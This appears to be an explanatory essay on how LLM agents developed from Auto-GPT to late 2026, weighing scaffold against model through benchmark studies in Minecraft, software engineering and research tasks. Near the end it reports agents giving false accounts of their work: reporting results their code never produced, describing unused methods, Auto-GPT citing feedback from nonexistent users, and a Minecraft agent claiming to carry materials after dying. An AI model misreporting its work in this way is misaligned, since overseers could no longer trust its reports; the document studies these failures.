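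The company AutoGPT turned from agents to workflows in 2024, but by 2026 it was presenting itself as an agent company again. Its marketing contrasts its "autonomous AI agents" with the workflows of the automation company Zapier, and names Gumloop among the alternatives to Zapier.

### Tests, tools and research

Auto-GPT became so popular that its developers were at one stage receiving a proposed code change every two hours, Naihin said, and they had no clear way to tell whether a change made the agent better. To measure progress, they built agbenchmark, a set of automatically scored tasks, and ran it repeatedly on several open-source agents. The success rate rose from about 35% to 55% during August 2023.

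Naihin called these results noisy and unsuitable for a research paper. Developers also used the benchmark to decide what to change, so the increase may partly reflect tuning to its tasks.

The team needed a common way to operate the many different agents it tested, so it adopted the Agent Protocol, a standard that Naihin credited to the AI Engineer Foundation. It specifies how other software creates a task for an agent, tells it to carry out a step and exchanges files with it. Auto-GPT's developers helped spread the standard. They also released Forge, a template for building new agents, and held a hackathon with $30,000 in prizes. An agent called evo.ninja won, and the team added it to the Auto-GPT repository as the "Current Best Agent".

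In *Autonomous Agents*, LangChain's developers published versions of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI rebuilt from LangChain's own components, with links to the originals. Programmers could then switch the language model, database or tools without rewriting the agent. One example used the Auto-GPT design as a web research assistant. LangChain's developers later added plan-and-execute agents and named BabyAGI as a main inspiration. The influence of BabyAGI's task list on LangChain is therefore better documented than that of Auto-GPT's loop, which resembled an agent LangChain already had.

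Researchers mostly used Auto-GPT as a system to evaluate. Mialon and colleagues tested it in GAIA, and Yang and colleagues tested it in simulated environments. These papers made Auto-GPT a reference point for researchers, but they did not show that its design was worth copying.

### Devin, Manus, Claude Code and OpenClaw

Many popular accounts treat Auto-GPT as the ancestor of later agents. *AutoGPT (Original 2023)*, a teaching page by the engineering school VIPS, lists the frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI as Auto-GPT's "intellectual descendants" but cites none of their developers. This is too simple for LangGraph, at least, because it came from LangChain, whose agents were older than Auto-GPT. Other accounts make the same claim about commercial products, including the programming agents Devin (Cognition) and Claude Code (Anthropic), the general-purpose agent Manus, and OpenAI's agents.

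Harrison Chase, LangChain's co-founder, compared Auto-GPT with later agents in Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, an interview from around January 2026. He said that running a model in a loop was "always the idea of agents from the start" and that "AutoGPT was basically this". He found the same basic design in Claude Code, Manus and Deep Research agents, which search the web at length and write a report.

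Chase was describing a shared design and did not speak for the makers of those products. The older ReAct loop could explain the resemblance equally well. Auto-GPT may still have mattered by making the idea famous. Chase thinks it captured people's imagination because the model was "completely deciding what to do". Some of those people plausibly went on to build commercial agents, but without statements from them this is a guess.

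OpenClaw resembles Auto-GPT in its purpose as well. It replies to emails, manages calendars and carries out other multi-step tasks, according to Nextrift's *OpenClaw Founder Joins OpenAI to Advance Next-Generation Personal Agents* (2026). Richards had hoped that Auto-GPT would take over such daily digital chores. But the wish to automate them is far too common for this similarity to be evidence that OpenClaw derives from Auto-GPT.

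There is firmer evidence that Claude Code influenced AutoGPT than the reverse. The AutoGPT Platform now uses part of Claude Code's technology. Its April 2026 release notes (AutoGPT, 2026) include an upgrade to the Claude Agent SDK, an agent-building package that Anthropic based on the scaffold behind Claude Code.

### Fixed steps or an open loop

Developers who saw the early agents fail could either take decisions away from the model or keep the loop and improve the model and its scaffold. Anthropic's essay *Building Effective Agents* (2024) calls the first approach a workflow, in which code written in advance determines the steps, and the second an agent, in which the model directs its own process.

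Fixed steps suit a job that someone already knows how to do and wants to repeat. The user can inspect each step and estimate its cost, and the model has fewer chances to choose a wrong action. Gumloop's founder believed that AI for business had to have "no margin for error". But a model inside a workflow can still make errors, such as writing a false sentence in an email. The bigger drawback is that someone has to foresee the steps, which is often impossible in research or debugging.

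LangChain has tried both structured workflows and looser loops run by the model. Chase recalled that the earliest models could do little more than answer one prompt or a short chain of them. Later models could choose the next step at particular points, and developers used LangGraph to arrange those points and the paths between them. By mid-2025 his team had noticed that successful products were letting the model run in a loop with less structure around it. LangChain responded with "deep agents", which still run on LangGraph but come with a planning tool, access to files and a way to shorten a history that grows too long.

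Other developers have made a similar choice. In *Building Effective AI Agents*, Anthropic promises advice on systems that grow more powerful as models improve "without growing more complex". In November 2026, Anthropic published a guide to "always-on" agents, which run indefinitely and decide how and when to act. It also described a team of 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic sells the models that such agents use, so it has a commercial interest in this approach, as Gumloop has in workflows.

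Chase does not think open loops are reliable enough to work unchecked, so he recommends them for jobs in which the agent produces a first draft and a person decides what to do with it. A programming agent, for instance, usually proposes a change for review. This avoids Naihin's requirement of 100% reliability, because a mistake in a draft wastes some of the reviewer's time but does not lose a contract. It only works if finding the mistakes is easier for the reviewer than doing the job.

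Open loops also still need a lot of human design. Chase said the detailed guidance developers once wrote into a graph had moved into the tools and written instructions, with "the same level of complexity". The instructions in some scaffolds run to hundreds of lines. Chase's team had to deal with helper agents that finished a long task and then replied, in effect, "Look at my work above". The main agent could not see that work because it received only the final reply.

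## How much depended on the scaffold and how much on the model

The 2023 tests left two possible explanations for Auto-GPT's failures. One is that the loop was sound but GPT-4 was too weak to run it. Xiao leaned towards this view, blaming GPT-4's poor ability to divide large problems into small ones. Many successful agents of 2026 still run much the same loop, which supports this explanation.

The other possibility is that GPT-4 could have done far more with better tools, feedback, memory and checks. Mialon and colleagues similarly guessed that Auto-GPT's prompt and settings lay behind its poor GAIA scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* ("harness" means scaffold). A model receives only the information its scaffold passes to it, so however capable it is, it cannot correct a mistake that this information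 leaves out.

To separate the two, one has to hold the model fixed and vary the scaffold, then do the reverse. Write *B(M, H)* for the score of model *M* in scaffold *H*. Then

- **effect of a new scaffold:** *B(M, H₂) − B(M, H₁)*
- **effect of a new model:** *B(M₂, H) − B(M₁, H)*

The effect of changing the scaffold can depend on the model, and vice versa, which statisticians call an interaction. If a scaffold raises one model's score by ten points and lowers another's by five, no single number describes the scaffold's effect. Scores also vary by chance, because the same model in the same scaffold solves somewhat different tasks each time it runs.

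### GPT-4 in a better scaffold

The most direct test of Auto-GPT's design against a rival was in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials to make tools of wood, stone, iron and finally diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *Voyager*, an agent that plays by writing short programs, and compared it with a version of Auto-GPT they had adapted to the game. Both agents used GPT-4 and controlled the player through Mineflayer, a programming library, so neither had to read the screen.

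The adapted AutoGPT split its goal into subgoals and worked through them in a ReAct loop. It received the player's state, messages from the game and any program errors. Voyager had the same information and three additions. GPT-4 proposed each new task based on what the agent owned and had already done. A second GPT-4 call judged whether each program had achieved its task and, if not, suggested a correction. The scaffold saved the programs that passed in a skill library and added the five most relevant to later prompts.

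The table gives the average number of rounds of prompting before an agent made its first tool of each kind. Each agent had three runs of up to 160 rounds.

| | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager reached wooden tools about 15 times faster than AutoGPT. The skill library explains little of this difference, since Voyager was nearly as fast without it. The library's benefit was clearer in a second test, in which the agents started in a new world and had three attempts to make each of four unfamiliar items. With the library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed 19 rounds on average. Without it, Voyager succeeded in 11 and needed about 30 rounds. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts, but succeeded in four when Wang and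 colleagues gave it Voyager's library.

In this second test, GPT-4 broke the task into subgoals for both agents, so Voyager's way of choosing tasks cannot explain the gap. Of the differences that Wang and colleagues list, the main one left is Voyager's separate check on each program, which Auto-GPT lacked. In another experiment, removing this check cut the number of different items Voyager found by 73%.

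The comparison has weaknesses, since Voyager's makers adapted Auto-GPT themselves, there were only three runs, and Auto-GPT's results varied widely between runs. A round of Voyager could also include an extra call to GPT-4. Still, the comparison is good evidence that Auto-GPT's scaffold left some of GPT-4's ability unused, at least in a game that gives clear feedback on what each action did.

The same paper reports that Voyager found 5.7 times as many different items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when GPT-3.5 did. With GPT-4, Voyager found 3.3 times as many as the rival scaffolds did with the same model. These ratios imply that Voyager with GPT-3.5 writing its programs found fewer items than the rival scaffolds did with GPT-4.

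### Four Gemini agents and the Ender Dragon

Voyager made one diamond tool in three runs. In October 2026, four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft by defeating the Ender Dragon, after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes the run. Like Voyager, the agents used Mineflayer, but the researchers gave them no list of tasks, skill library or game-specific tools. Their instructions about the game were one paragraph and a note that they were a team.

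The agents wrote 42 helper functions of their own. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command, and all four eventually used a function with the fix, in a total of 655 programs. To find the underground stronghold that leads to the dragon, one agent went to two places and at each threw an object that flies towards the stronghold. It recorded the objects' paths and calculated that the lines crossed at a point 43 metres from the stronghold's actual location.

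The 2026 agents had a different scaffold from Voyager's as well as a better model, so their results don't show that the better model alone made Voyager's scaffold unnecessary. Each agent had a full programming workspace, a memory shared with the team and a way to shorten its history when it grew too long. The agents were also given general instructions to verify the result of every action, build reusable tools and record lessons. Voyager had used separate modules for much of what these instructions covered.

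The budgets also differed. The four players made roughly 24,000 model calls before the win, at a list price of about $520. The two experiments therefore cannot show how much of the progress came from the model. Someone would have to run GPT-4 in the 2026 scaffold and Gemini 4 in Voyager's to find out. The win also came from a single run on Easy difficulty, by a model that had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training.

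### Better models in a simple scaffold

The contributions of the scaffold and the model are easier to compare in programming. The scaffold mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, a command line. It does not manage the context window, so a run stops when its history no longer fits. Auto-GPT was more elaborate, with twenty commands and retrieval memory.

Developers often test mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), it solved 52.8% of them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han tried newer models on the 45 tasks that human annotators had expected to take more than an hour. With mini-SWE-agent, the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved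 15 in one run and 13 in a second, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. The longest in February 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6's, at about 14.5 hours, more than 200 times as long.

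METR did not use the same scaffold for all these models, but the choice seems to have mattered little. In February, METR (2026) tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and found that neither product did better than METR's default scaffolds, one of which is a plain ReAct loop.

The long horizons are rough estimates. METR (2026) enlarged its test to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. In March, METR (2026) reported that one possible correction to its statistics would lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, and it could not rule out a 60% reduction. Even a 60% reduction would leave Opus 4.6 with a horizon of 5.8 hours, nearly 90 times GPT-4's.

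These results favour the first explanation. GPT-4 remained limited to very short software tasks even in METR's scaffolds, which had none of Auto-GPT's particular faults. Voyager suggests that a better scaffold would have made Auto-GPT more useful, but it probably still could not have done the long, open-ended jobs its users wanted.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds often matter more than models when the models are of similar ability. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold had no retries, checks or compression of the history. The improved one added retries and compression, and the full one also checked for loops and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

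| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within the same scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues found that the average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance between models.

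That ratio depends on which models and scaffolds were compared. The researchers chose three models that were close together on a leaderboard, then built scaffolds that differed as much as possible in the features they thought important. The ratio would be very different if the table included GPT-4 and Opus 5.5. The result is useful to someone choosing between near-equal models, but it is little help in explaining progress since 2023.

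Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds that people use in practice, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered the outcome of 26%.

Some pairings of scaffold and model did matter. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds on the larger set of tasks, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. The same model could also cost up to four times as much to run in one scaffold as in another.

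The two studies can both be right. Three mature products may all avoid the faults that Zhang and colleagues built into their minimal scaffold. Wasted steps may also have badly hurt performance in that experiment because of its 50-step limit. In Liu and Han's tests, by comparison, one model took 141 steps per hard task in mini-SWE-agent.

Scaffolds differ more in performance outside programming, and when a general-purpose one is compared with a specialised one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested nine models on nine benchmarks and included a general-purpose scaffold on three of them. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research, a specialised scaffold beat the general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialised scaffold won 11 of 12. The paper also found that the better scaffold for using websites depended on the model,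 with Claude models doing better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models in SeeAct. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that a researcher named Starace compared five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark on which Auto-GPT had done very badly, and found that the scaffold could change a model's score by up to 28 points.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed the leaderboard's data, by then nearly 30,000 runs, and found about even odds that models accounted for more of the variation than scaffolds did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they estimated that two scaffolds' rankings of the same models would agree at 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 on the website test. These estimates are very uncertain because most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, and they calculate that adding more tasks would barely reduce the uncertainty.

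In programming, the advantage of a good scaffold seems to have shrunk as models improved. In the survey's figures for SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored 23.2% in SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its steps, and 38.8% in Agentless, which largely fixes them. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6% across both models. Different teams produced these figures, so the trend is suggestive at best. If it is real, it helps explain why developers turned to fixed workflows in 2023 and 2024 and have since returned to looser loops.

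### Small changes that still help

Changing only the scaffold can substantially raise even a strong model's score. Zhang and colleagues cite work at LangChain that raised one model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5% with a new prompt, added checks and other changes to the surrounding software. The tuned scaffold did worse with a different model.

Rodionov (2026) made a much smaller change in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*. His agent played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. He added an instruction encouraging the model to stop and report when it had difficulty. When it did, a script resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice. The average score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and how much reasoning it used.

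An agent with a scaffold written for these games still did better. Rodionov therefore had a script, rather than the model, decide when to reset a game. This closed between 34% and 60% of the gap, although the script followed a rule that was already in the model's instructions. The higher-scoring runs also used more computation, and Rodionov could not tell how much of the improvement came from that.

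### Training models to be agents

It has become harder to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, because developers now train models for agent work and so build in some of what scaffolds once had to supply. Auto-GPT's prompt had to explain how to write a command, with no guarantee that GPT-4 would keep to the format. In June 2023 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that it had trained to produce such commands. Developers have since trained models on long records of tool use, including failed commands and recoveries from them.

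This training can also tie a model to one scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on runs from one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower in another. Someone comparing scaffolds would attribute that drop to the scaffold, though the training caused it. But not every model has this problem. Claude Opus 5.5, whose developer also makes Claude Code, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

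Recovering from errors also depends on both the scaffold and the model. The scaffold has to return the error message or run the test, and the model has to understand the result and change its approach. METR's 2023 agents often received the error message but blamed the wrong cause. In a sample of runs on three benchmarks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that agents that fixed an error midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and those that checked their results with tools were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Easier tasks may also be easier to check, so checking may not have caused all of the difference.

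### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents can now pursue one goal for more than a day, write their own tools and recover from hundreds of failures. They can solve most well-specified software problems, including many that would take a skilled person a full working day. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than 93% of the easier SWE-bench Verified tasks in all three scaffolds Liu and Han tried.

Language-model agents are much less dependable than their best results suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of 14.5 hours, but it reached an 80% chance only on tasks of about an hour.

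Agents remain particularly weak at open-ended research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks each, based on published science, from forming an idea to reviewing the finished report. The researchers sorted the failures in the 800 runs into 45 patterns. Some agents reported results that their own code had not produced, or described methods they had never used, much as Auto-GPT had reported feedback from users who did not exist. The researchers thought the common problem was that agents did not reliably check their conclusions against their evidence and revise them.

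Fei and colleagues attribute this to the models, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. Their experiment cannot establish that, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Six ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in its own scaffold. The patterns could also appear because all three scaffolds lack the same useful check. The researchers leave open whether a different scaffold would help.

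The Minecraft agents caught some false reports. One agent's program announced success by mistake, and the agent withdrew the announcement two minutes later. Another agent noticed that a teammate had claimed to be carrying materials home one second after burning to death. These agents could check claims against the state of the game, but 70 of the 100 research tasks had no score or target that an agent could use to measure its progress.
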